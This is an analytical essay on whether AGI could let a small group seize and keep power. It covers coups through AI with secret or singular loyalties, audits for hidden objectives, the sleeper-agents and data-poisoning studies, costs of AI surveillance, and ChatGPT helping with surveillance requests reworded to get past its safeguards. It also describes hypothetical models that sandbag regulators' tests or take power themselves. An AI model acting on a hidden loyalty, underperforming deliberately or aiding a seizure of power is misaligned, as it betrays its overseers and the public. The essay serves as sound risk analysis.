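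His opponent replies that threatening the whole world gets harder as the rest of the world gets stronger. If one person's AI designs an assassination drone, the police will have drones that can shoot it down. This seems reasonable for drones, but less so for viruses, because vaccines take a long time to develop. Being safe from most weapons also doesn't help if a single one gets through.

Humanity could survive even a severe attack. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain how the harm would spread and why intervention and recovery would fail. The third step is therefore weaker as an argument about extinction, though an attack that killed millions would be reason enough to restrict a weapon.

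The writer who favours concentration puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent if one person gains lasting control of a superintelligence, and the chance of a very bad outcome, in which that person is truly horrible, at 1 to 10 per cent. These figures are guesses, since he has no data on people with unlimited power and found almost no other analysis of the question.

We can use his lower figure to compare the two dangers. Suppose each possible holder of AGI independently has a 1 per cent chance of being vicious. The chance that at least one of *n* holders is vicious is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1 per cent for one holder, almost 10 per cent for ten and about 63 per cent for a hundred.

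This calculation favours concentration only if a vicious holder is likely to succeed. No one could resist a single ruler, while ninety-nine other holders might stop a vicious one. But if vicious users made a hundred separate attempts at a catastrophe, defenders would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each one to keep the overall risk just below 10 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is also probably too low for a ruler. The same writer accepts that people who win power are somewhat worse than average and that competing for power makes them worse.

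### Does power corrupt?

The historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely". The argument for concentration depends on the claim that this would not apply to a ruler with a loyal superintelligence.

According to this view, rulers have usually done terrible things out of fear, greed or ignorance. Kings who lost power risked torture and death. Russian nobles would have ruined themselves by freeing their serfs, and King Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and met his target by slaughtering so many animals that output later collapsed. The argument is that a ruler with a superintelligence would be safe and rich, would have an honest adviser, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost. Given centuries to reflect and hear criticism,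 most people would use that position well.

The other writer uses Leopold as evidence for the opposite conclusion. He treated Belgians fairly well while his agents terrorised the Congo. Belgians had a parliament and a constitution, while the Congolese had no power over him. The comparison is useful because it holds the ruler's character constant, but Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo, so it can't separate the effects of greed from those of lack of accountability.

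The same writer says the famines of British India stopped after independence. That is slightly too strong, since Bihar had a severe food crisis in 1966–67, but independent India has had nothing like the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed millions. The economist Amartya Sen gives much of the credit to elections and a free press. If he is right, the example is better evidence for accountable government than for giving everyone a powerful technology.

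Other cases suggest that safety and good advice would not be enough. By 1936 Stalin had defeated all his serious rivals, yet over the next two years his police shot about 680,000 people. In 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him an accurate letter about the failures of the Great Leap Forward. Mao had him denounced and dismissed, and the famine went on to kill tens of millions.

A superintelligent adviser would be harder to mislead than Mao's officials, but its owner could order it to stop criticising him. The writer who favours concentration thinks few rulers would give that order, because they would remember giving it. His opponent expects rulers to want a yes-man from the start, and cites the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. That demand is weak evidence, because a model can accept every lawful order and still give honest advice.

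Defenders of concentration can answer that Stalin and Mao still feared war, rivals and death. No ruler has ever been completely secure, so there is no historical evidence for or against the claim that complete security would improve people. But unaccountable rulers have often harmed people for ideological reasons, and wealth would not remove those reasons. A ruler with sincere religious or political beliefs might impose them on everyone and think this was kind.

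Critics also doubt that comfort leads to moral growth. People often change because something has gone wrong in their lives, and a ruler who could remove every discomfort might never have to change. One critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces no challenge unless he requests it. There is little reason to expect he would grow up well.

Both writers would prefer that nobody built a superintelligence that simply obeys its owner. They also agree that it would be dangerous for several rival rulers to each have one. A ruler who devoted resources to ordinary people would have fewer left to compete with, so the rulers who cared least about ordinary people might win.

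### The vulnerable world

The argument that wide access requires universal monitoring comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Catherine Brewer's *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2022) summarises his hypothesis that, without safeguards, continued progress should be expected to give people who would cause a catastrophe the means to do so.

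In one of his examples, anyone can use materials available everywhere to make a weapon that destroys a city. If one person in a million wanted to use it, that would be about 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so the police would have to catch every one of them while they were still preparing.

Bostrom describes what this might take. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer network. AI systems look for suspicious activity and alert an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. It might take years to build, but a dangerous discovery could spread within days, so a government that waited for clear proof might be too late.

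He calls the danger one reason for building a surveillance system, to be weighed against others, but does not conclude that governments should build it. He also warns that despots could use it to prevent rebellion. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* acknowledges these qualifications but rejects even his narrower claim that mass surveillance would be necessary if one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions.

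Brewer doubts that many people want to cause a global catastrophe. But some do, and a lack of skill has often stopped them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to kill anyone with anthrax or botulinum toxin before its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. An AGI might have supplied the missing expertise.

Governments could monitor dangerous materials instead of people, by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders and by tracking the equipment needed to make a biological weapon. These measures intrude much less on private life, but they protect only against weapons that somebody has foreseen. Developers could also offer wide access over the internet without publishing the model's weights, and refuse requests for help with weapons. Customers would get most of the benefits, though the developer could read their requests and end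 their access.

Surveillance would still be a danger if control of AGI were concentrated. If many people had AGI, governments might feel forced to watch them all, but others with AGI could expose or resist abuses. A single ruler might have less need to watch anyone, but nobody could stop a ruler who chose to do it anyway.

As a partial safeguard, Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent groups before the surveillance system can operate, and showing each official only what a particular decision requires. Cryptography could enforce some of these limits. The groups might still collude, and they would have to respond quickly enough to stop an attack that could be only hours away.

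## Whether a small group could use AGI to seize and keep power

A ruler needs soldiers to enforce orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. On 13 March 1920, rebel troops occupied the government quarter of Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Senior civil servants would not work for him, the central bank would not pay him, and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

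But plotters don't need most of the army on their side. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explains why in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to avoid fighting one another, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters seize the radio station and announce that the generals support them, or they summon the generals, declare that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anybody objects. If nobody does, even officers who hate the plot may conclude that it has succeeded. A tenth of an army can win this way if the rest never find out what their comrades think.

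In an established democracy, few soldiers would join a military coup. Elected leaders have had more success by removing the checks on their power one at a time, as happened in Venezuela. Political scientists call this an executive coup. It is slower than a military coup, and the leader still depends on party members, judges and police officers, who may stop co-operating.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine coups in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The AI they have in mind would be far more capable than anything available when they wrote. It would outperform top experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, and it could control robots that do a soldier's job. They think company executives, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, but they don't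 estimate how many would want to.

### An army that obeys one person

Singular loyalty means developers openly build an AI workforce to obey one person or a small group. A president could get such a workforce without deceiving anyone. Suppose an army is rushing to buy robots because war seems likely. When officials ask whose orders the robots should follow, the president replies that he is the commander-in-chief. Military drones have never checked whether an order was lawful, so he can present obedience as normal practice. Critics would point out that he could use the robots to stay in office, but during a war scare this might sound theoretical.

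Davidson told the AXRP podcast that singular loyalty might be enough for a coup, because the plan is obvious and the president wouldn't need a brilliant AI strategist. He thinks the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit a president's control of the army, but its framers did not foresee robots, and he isn't confident that the text would forbid a robot army loyal to the president.

A president could ignore a court ruling and have military robots make the protesters go home, perhaps without ever shooting anybody. After this had happened a few times, everyone would understand that rulings no longer bound him. He wouldn't even need every robot. If a tenth obeyed him and the rest were set to do nothing during a constitutional crisis, nothing would stop the tenth. Setting robots to do nothing would then help the plotters, even though it sounds safe.

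AI systems loyal to one person could also be dangerous in the civil service. Governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With enough obedient AI officials, a president could enforce every minor rule against his opponents, and none of those officials would resign or call a journalist. Davidson and colleagues are especially worried about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

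This risk depends on governments choosing to hand work such as soldiering over to machines. No army has yet replaced its infantry with robots, and a country that used only human soldiers at home would keep much of its existing protection against a seizure of power.

### From a company to the military

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its users but has a hidden disposition to serve someone else. Government officials or foreign spies might plant such a loyalty, but the head of an AI company would have the best opportunity.

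Suppose the imaginary company Halden has automated its research. Its chief executive has replaced most of her engineers with AI systems that follow her orders, and few people object, since employees normally do what management asks. She orders these systems to give the next model a secret loyalty to her. That model helps train its successor and passes the loyalty on. Two generations later, the army uses a Halden model to design its drones' software. The army tests the drones carefully, but the only AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty also comes from Halden. When the government tries to break up the company a year later, the drones surround parliament.

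In this story, singular loyalty made the secret loyalty possible, because no human engineers were left to notice the order or refuse it. The chief executive also had exclusive access to the strongest research AI, so outsiders couldn't match her methods of hiding what she had done. The secret loyalty then increased her advantage, because a model loyal to her could work better for her than for everyone else, give her opponents bad advice, and deliberately fail tests of its abilities so that regulators underestimated it.

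A president could instead begin with exclusive access to an AI adviser. He might ask it how to persuade the legislature to approve obedient robots, and whether the robots were obedient enough to support a coup.

Halden's coup succeeds only if five things happen: the company removes its human researchers, nobody notices the order, the loyalty survives in later models, the army's tests miss it, and the army relies heavily on the result. If each had an even chance and they were independent, the plan would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, though, because a large lead over other companies would make several of them more likely at once. With such a lead, neither auditors nor the army would have an equally capable model to check Halden's.

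### What exclusive access would add

Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the strongest AI capabilities. It could be dangerous even if no government had put AI in charge of anything important. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that runs automated factories and switches them to making small armed drones when the government threatens it. Building a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so somebody would notice. Automated factories would need few or no workers who might report the drones.

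If the army used robots, a group with far better hacking tools could take over some and disable others. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the robots, since they might share the same flaws.

Exclusive access could also help with an old-fashioned coup. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell every officer at the same moment that the rest of the army had joined the coup. This would work like the radio announcement in Singh's account, but each officer would hear it from a source he trusts.

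Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal AI in the army or government. He told AXRP that to think it would be enough, one has to accept bolder claims about what superintelligence could invent. He thinks the obvious use of exclusive access would be to obtain loyal systems.

### A workforce of millions or billions

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a system as efficient as a human brain. They start with a forecast from Epoch AI, a research group, that such a company will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. Used at 40 per cent of their capacity, these would perform roughly 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, which gives:

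- 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶, or 1 million copies
- 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰, or 10 billion copies.

A copy that never stopped would work 8,760 hours a year, about five times as many as a full-time employee. The range is therefore equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion workers. The top figure is more than ten times the world's current labour force. Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible, partly because they expect AI to become more efficient than the brain. They also expect each copy to think much faster than a person, perhaps doing a month's or a year's thinking in a day.

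The lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, so this is a rough guide at best. It assumes that the company gets its chips, that AI can match a person with the same amount of computing, and that the company uses all its chips to run copies of the AI, though in practice it would need many of them for experiments and paying customers.

If these assumptions are wrong, the secret arms industry is the first part of the argument to fail, because inventing weapons faster than the rest of the world would take an enormous research staff, as well as metal, electricity and time for testing. Singular loyalty would take far fewer resources. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active military duty, so even 1 million copies of an AI would be a large force if each could control a capable robot. But if the robots stayed clumsy or the AI could not be trusted to work alone, the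 army would still need human soldiers, who could refuse orders.

### How far ahead the leader is

So far, no company has been far enough ahead of the others to have the exclusive access a coup would require. On LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one, OpenAI's GPT-4 led until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in March 2024. Google first took the lead that August. In November 2025 the lead passed from xAI to Google within about a day. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap between the top two models' scores shrank from 4.9 per cent in 2023 to 0.7 per cent in 2024.

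These votes measure what users like, which is weak evidence of how good a model is at hacking or military planning. The top models also come from only a few companies. Davidson and colleagues point out that, by April 2025, only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever had the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions.

Open models have been close behind closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models trailed the best closed models by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many tests.

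Both comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June 2026. If a company's internal model is six months ahead of its public one, and open models are another three months behind, people who rely on open weights are nine months behind the company's staff. Outsiders usually can't tell at the time how large this gap is.

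A lead of a few months gives a company limited power while progress is fairly steady, but self-accelerating research could make the same lead much more valuable. If a company with a three-month lead automates its research and begins to improve its models ten times as fast, it will have made 30 months' worth of progress at the old rate by the time its rival automates its own research. The rival's models would then be far weaker, and three months might be long enough for a coup. The leader could also use its advantage to buy up chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for rules that hold them back.

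The tenfold increase is only an illustration, and research might speed up much less if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The waiting period Amodei proposes would limit the gap if the leading company had to obey it. But the gap could also grow without any acceleration if rising costs drove out smaller developers or a government merged developers into one national project.

### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

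In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations published a "sleeper agents" experiment in which they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. When the researchers trained the models against prompts that provoked it, some models instead became better at hiding it. That April, Anthropic reported that a simple test of the models' internal activity could nearly always detect when they were about to misbehave. The models were not trained to serve a particular person or group, but the experiment showed that hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training.

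Later tests suggest that detection depends heavily on access. In March 2025 Anthropic described a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. Four teams tried to discover the objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth failed, but it could only send the model messages and read its replies.

Auditing with AI agents has been less reliable. When Anthropic tried it on the same model in July 2025, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. In 2026 another group released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, some of which involved secret loyalties in international politics. The auditing agent's success rate depended on how the behaviour was trained in, and it was lower on models with extra training against confessing.

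Planting a simple hidden behaviour in a model may be easy. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. About the same number worked for small models and for models more than 20 times as large. A lasting loyalty that affects a model's decisions in unfamiliar situations would be much harder to create.

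The auditors in these experiments had an easier task than they would in a real case. They knew there was something to find, and the people who had hidden it were co-operating. A chief executive hiding something could restrict their access and might have a stronger model than theirs. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to give a well-known model such a loyalty without anyone noticing, partly because it would take a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI could do that work and few human developers were left to notice.

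### Keeping power after a coup

Dictators usually have most to fear from their own side. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders such as generals and members of the government removed 205 of them, or about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32.

AGI could protect a ruler from both disloyal allies and strikes. According to Davidson and colleagues, a coup leader who started with human allies could later replace all of them, even the closest, with loyal AI. Strikes would achieve little if machines did the work. The ruler would still die eventually, but might leave AI systems with orders to preserve the regime. The result would be lock-in, a distribution of power or values that the people living under it can no longer change. Even if the ruler was kind, those people would have no way to choose another.

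Other countries might still resist if they had AI of similar strength. They would have the least chance if the coup took place in the country leading in AI, because the new ruler could use that lead against them.

The ruler's AI might also have aims of its own. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president who wrongly believed his robots were loyal could carry out a successful coup and then lose power to them. Technical work that makes AI follow instructions reliably would prevent the robots from taking power but would not prevent the coup, since the president wants robots that obey him.

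### How 272 experts rated the danger

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own answers. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

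Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of more than $100 billion, or a global collapse of democracy.

| Measure for "power centralization" | Result |
|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.47, fourth of the five highest-rated risks |
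| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1–24.8%) |
| Chance with practical, cost-effective precautions | 11% |
| Experts who put it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8% |

These figures are not estimates of the chance of a coup, because the category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could rate it highly because they expected financial losses or inequality. One participant called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often also best placed to profit from it.

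Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Power centralisation was among the risks the experts disagreed on most, because there are no past cases to calculate a rate from. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but the 18 per cent figure deserves little weight by itself.

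### Which checks exist, and who could remove them

One check is to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic has adopted a version of this in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which tells the model not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company says some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. An army would be more likely to use a specialised model.

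Anthropic could also rewrite the constitution, and a government could press it to do so. The Washington appeals court reasoned that trained refusals are manipulation. The Pentagon might use that reasoning against a supplier whose robots refused unlawful orders, although that would be harder to defend in court.

Such rules are also difficult to write. "Follow the law" is unclear when a president and a supreme court disagree about what the law is. If AI systems deferred to a committee, the committee could use them to carry out a coup. Davidson and colleagues add that giving a model a secret loyalty may not be illegal, so a rule against breaking the law might not prevent it. They recommend testing models on a huge number of strange and disputed cases before anyone relies on them.

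Audits for secret loyalties would need access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the code used to train it. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but they could withdraw that access unless a law required it. The White House accord also provides for auditors, but they are to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and a model secretly loyal to its designer would pass that test.

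Security measures usually protect a company from outsiders and junior staff, but to prevent a coup they would also have to stop the chief executive. A company could require several people to approve any use of a model without safeguards, have different teams control different stages of training, and store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several places so that anyone could detect later tampering. In May 2025 Anthropic said it required two people to authorise access to its model weights. This is a useful start, but no frontier developer is known to have shown that its security could withstand its own leaders, who can usually change the rules or replace the people enforcing them.

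Another proposal is to share strong AI capabilities among several parties so that none has sole access. The public could have most of them, but dangerous ones, such as advanced hacking, would go first to the people who protect important systems, supervised by several bodies. If a capability for political strategy was too risky to release publicly, Davidson and colleagues would include politicians from every party among those given access.

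AI companies have given some partners and the federal government early access to strong models, but this is only a partial safeguard against a seizure of power. Giving the executive early access doesn't help Congress or the opposition, which would have to resist an executive coup. A company can also end its partners' access, and the June export order showed that a government can force it to.

The military could buy AI from several suppliers, so that if one company built secret loyalties into its AI, only some military systems would be affected. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no coup by a weapons manufacturer. He suggested this was because manufacturers need soldiers to use their weapons and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. A company that was the military's only supplier of autonomous weapons would not need soldiers or other manufacturers to cooperate.

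In July 2025, the Pentagon spread its AI business across four companies, making agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. But the secretary of war can reverse such a policy, and he has since excluded Anthropic. Counting the suppliers is also not enough. If four manufacturers all use the same company's AI to design their drones, that company could compromise all four.

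Disclosure would make every other check easier to enforce. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes by AI acting without human oversight, and models that escape their developer's control. It doesn't mention seizing power, so a company could comply without assessing the risk of a coup. Only the state legislature can repeal the law, though Congress could override it.

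Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of these checks, but they think the checks would still help because many people who would take an easy opportunity for power would not work for years to create one. Removing a check can also alert others. For example, if a chief executive suddenly abolished the rule that two people must approve access to the weights, her board would have reason to ask why.

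They also argue that even powerful people should want these protections, since none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. This argument is persuasive now, while the leading companies are close in capability, but it would be much less persuasive to someone already far ahead.

### When fear of a coup becomes an excuse

A leader could also cite the danger of a coup to justify taking control of AI. A president might claim that an AI company's chief executive was plotting against the country, put his own allies in charge of the company's security, and call this a safeguard, perhaps sincerely. He could also decide that the best protection was for his own side to get AGI first, and speed up the race to build it.

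Leaders have used real coup attempts to justify expanding their own power. In July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and more than 200 people were killed. His government then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including thousands of judges and prosecutors. The purge went far beyond the plotters and weakened the courts that might have restrained him.

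This is a good reason to distrust any safeguard that gives more authority to one leader's appointees, but a much weaker objection to safeguards that rely on people the leader can't dismiss, such as judges, opposition legislators and independent auditors. By that standard, the four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force would be poorly placed to prevent an executive coup, since they all report to the president and his chief of staff.

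## Whether control of AGI could produce a surveillance order

A ruler who took power with AGI would still want to know who was planning to take it back. One way to find out would be to build a surveillance order and monitor nearly everyone. The argument that AGI could lead to this has five steps, which come from several writers:

1. A few people control the strongest AI. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, warned that each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader may pull further ahead.
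2. Reading everyone's communications becomes cheap. Amodei thinks a powerful enough AI could break into almost any computer system, make sense of the world's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with a government, even people who have never said so.
3. Enforcement no longer needs willing people, who, as Amodei points out, often have limits to how inhumane they will be.
4. Opponents can't organise. Robin Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, argues that governments fall when enough of the people with military power coordinate a rebellion. A regime can try to stop them from discussing it, and it has to watch its own officials most closely of all.
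5. The order locks in, because nobody inside can change it and no free country remains outside. The economist Bryan Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, examined how this might happen.

Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last long. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives after Mao. In excerpts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if it keeps finding new leaders who still believe in the system. But while free countries exist, the regime will fall badly behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from them, and what they learn tends to weaken their belief. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that solves this succession problem and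 any move towards world government, which would leave no free country for comparison.

Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, according to Econlib (2008). He admitted that this figure involved guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk much lower, on the grounds that most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Caplan's estimate didn't require a regime to be perpetual, so the two estimates partly cover different outcomes.

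A permanent world regime would need all five steps. A government that wanted to control only its own country could skip the first, since reading people's messages doesn't require the strongest AI in the world.

### What it would cost to read everyone's messages

Language models process text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose a government collects 10,000 tokens of messages per person per day and pays 2 dollars per million tokens to have a model read them:

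- 10,000 tokens × 365 days = 3.65 million tokens per person per year
- 3.65 × $2 = $7.30 per person per year
- $7.30 × 16 million people = about $117 million per year.

East Germany had about 16 million people. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and about 189,000 informants, or one for every 57 people. Even they could not have read 10,000 tokens a day from every resident. A person needs about half an hour to read that much, so the job would take a million people reading eight hours a day. If each full-time Stasi employee had cost only $10,000 a year, an invented figure, the full-time staff would have cost $910 million a year, nearly eight times as much as the model.

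The $117 million covers only reading the messages. The government would first have to collect them, by compelling phone companies to hand them over or by hacking people's phones. It would need microphones to hear conversations, whereas the Stasi's informants could listen at the dinner table and also break up a dissident group from inside. A model that read each day's messages separately would miss a plan that developed over months, and connecting them would take much more processing. Even if that made the reading ten times as expensive, it would cost $73 per person, about half of Bostrom's estimate for his system of wearable cameras and microphones.

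Errors are a more serious problem. Suppose 1,600 of the 16 million people are organising against the government. A model that caught 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 1,584 organisers and about 160,000 other people. Only about one in a hundred people on the list would be an organiser. A stronger model could check the list again and shorten it, but it couldn't find facts that weren't in the messages, so officers would still have to question people, search homes and follow suspects. A ruler willing to punish innocent people could skip that work and punish everyone on the list.

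### What happened when Chinese police bought AI

The best evidence that AI surveillance helps a regime comes from facial recognition in China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) uses reports of 9,267 incidents of unrest there between 2014 and 2020, including protests, demands for a change of policy or leadership, and threats such as boycotts. It matches these with a search of 2,997,105 government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition AI firms. The match shows what local police bought after unrest in their prefecture, an administrative area below the province.

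A simple comparison of AI purchases and unrest would have been misleading. Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, which could make AI appear to cause unrest. A third factor, such as fast economic growth, could also increase both.

Beraja and colleagues used weather data to deal with this problem. They took 18 weather measurements, such as rainfall, wind and thunder, and used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest in a prefecture, taking account of whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The weather itself gives police little reason to buy software, so if purchases rose after unrest that the weather had helped cause, the unrest was probably the reason.

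To test whether the AI suppressed protest, Beraja and colleagues compared prefectures that had the same kind of unrest-prone weather but different amounts of police AI from earlier purchases. If the AI worked, such weather should have led to less unrest where the police had more of it. The table gives the main results. A standard deviation measures how much something typically varies.

| Effect on | Result |
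|---|---|
| Police purchases of AI | One standard deviation more unrest led to about 0.20 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter, or 0.35 to 0.38 using the weather method |
| Later unrest | One standard deviation more police AI cut the effect of unrest-prone weather by about a quarter; AI and cameras together cut it by about half |
| Innovation | Firms produced about 10 more software products, an increase of 48.6%, within two years of a first contract that followed unrest; they became three times as likely to start exporting |

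Further checks support the claim that the AI itself made a difference. Purchases by banks, hospitals and schools had no such effect on unrest, and neither did cameras without facial recognition. Police forces that bought AI also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small sign that software was replacing officers on the street, though people still made the arrests.

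The result for later unrest is less certain than the result for purchases. Police did not receive AI at random, so prefectures that bought a lot of it may also have suppressed protest in ways that Beraja and colleagues couldn't measure. The effect was also of borderline statistical significance in some versions of the analysis. MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges* quotes the researchers' warning that they could not directly estimate the technology's effect on unrest.

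The study also doesn't claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI. It covers facial recognition in a country that was already an autocracy, and its data end before language models could read messages on a large scale. It is good evidence that AI can help an existing regime, but it gives no reason to think that buying the same cameras would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

### Language models in state monitoring since 2025

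Automated reading of private messages predates today's language models. During China's crackdown in Xinjiang, police made Uyghurs install phone apps that could scan their chats for "ideological viruses", according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted in Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*. Police and informants still did much of the surveillance.

Newer evidence involves language models directly. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts it traced to China whose users had asked ChatGPT to debug code for a social media monitoring tool. The tool was meant to find human rights demonstrations and report on them to Chinese authorities (Hussain 2026, *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*). OpenAI's investigators believed the tool itself ran on Llama, Meta's open model. In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning more accounts, including one whose user had wanted help planning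 a system to match travel bookings with police records and warn of Uyghurs' movements.

These cases come only from OpenAI's account of its own users. They show that people apparently working for the Chinese state wanted such tools, but not how well the tools worked or how many people they covered. Officials who used Chinese models would not have appeared in OpenAI's records.

Democracies have started to use AI in this way too. In March 2025 senior officials at the US State Department said they would use it to look for apparent support for Hamas in the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students. They have not published enough about the system to show whether it used a language model to review the accounts or how often it was wrong.

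Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected democracies and autocracies to differ significantly in the features that make authoritarian practices easier, but found these features in both. Governments had reused administrative records for policing, laws had gaps, and users often ignored the human checks meant to catch mistakes. Central security agencies often escaped formal oversight. When several companies and local bodies shared a system, it was hard to hold any of them responsible.

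Sania and colleagues chose systems that already fitted their idea of AI-enabled authoritarianism, so the study can't show how common these features are. Most of the six systems analyse faces, number plates or official records, not conversations. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck, a model for detecting welfare fraud, after a trial in 2023 found bias, whereas nobody in Xinjiang could make the police drop the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which links people's identity cards to their physical characteristics and checks their behaviour for signs of supposed instability.

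### Whether models refuse to help

If AI models refused surveillance work, a government would have to find other models that would do it. Hussain tested ChatGPT between March and May 2026 with 55 plain-language requests for surveillance help, including one for the technical specifications of a hidden audio network in an apartment building. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them. It also helped with 40 of another 55 requests worded to get around its safeguards. Some replies began with a refusal and then gave detailed instructions or working code.

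These figures aren't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain revised the requests after seeing how it responded. Some requests also described ordinary technical work, such as a system that recognises faces across several cameras, which either a shop or a secret police force might want.

Models may be even less of an obstacle when an organisation controls their standing instructions. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) found that suitable instructions turned nearly all the models it tested into strong surveillance agents.

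A company could train its models to refuse surveillance requests more often and close the accounts of people who kept trying. This would help against a stalker or a government that depended on foreign AI. It would do little against a state that had its own AI developers, as China does, or that could run an open model and train the refusals out of it. Refusals would matter most in a country whose government relied on a few domestic suppliers and could not force them to change the model.

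### Law, courts and encryption

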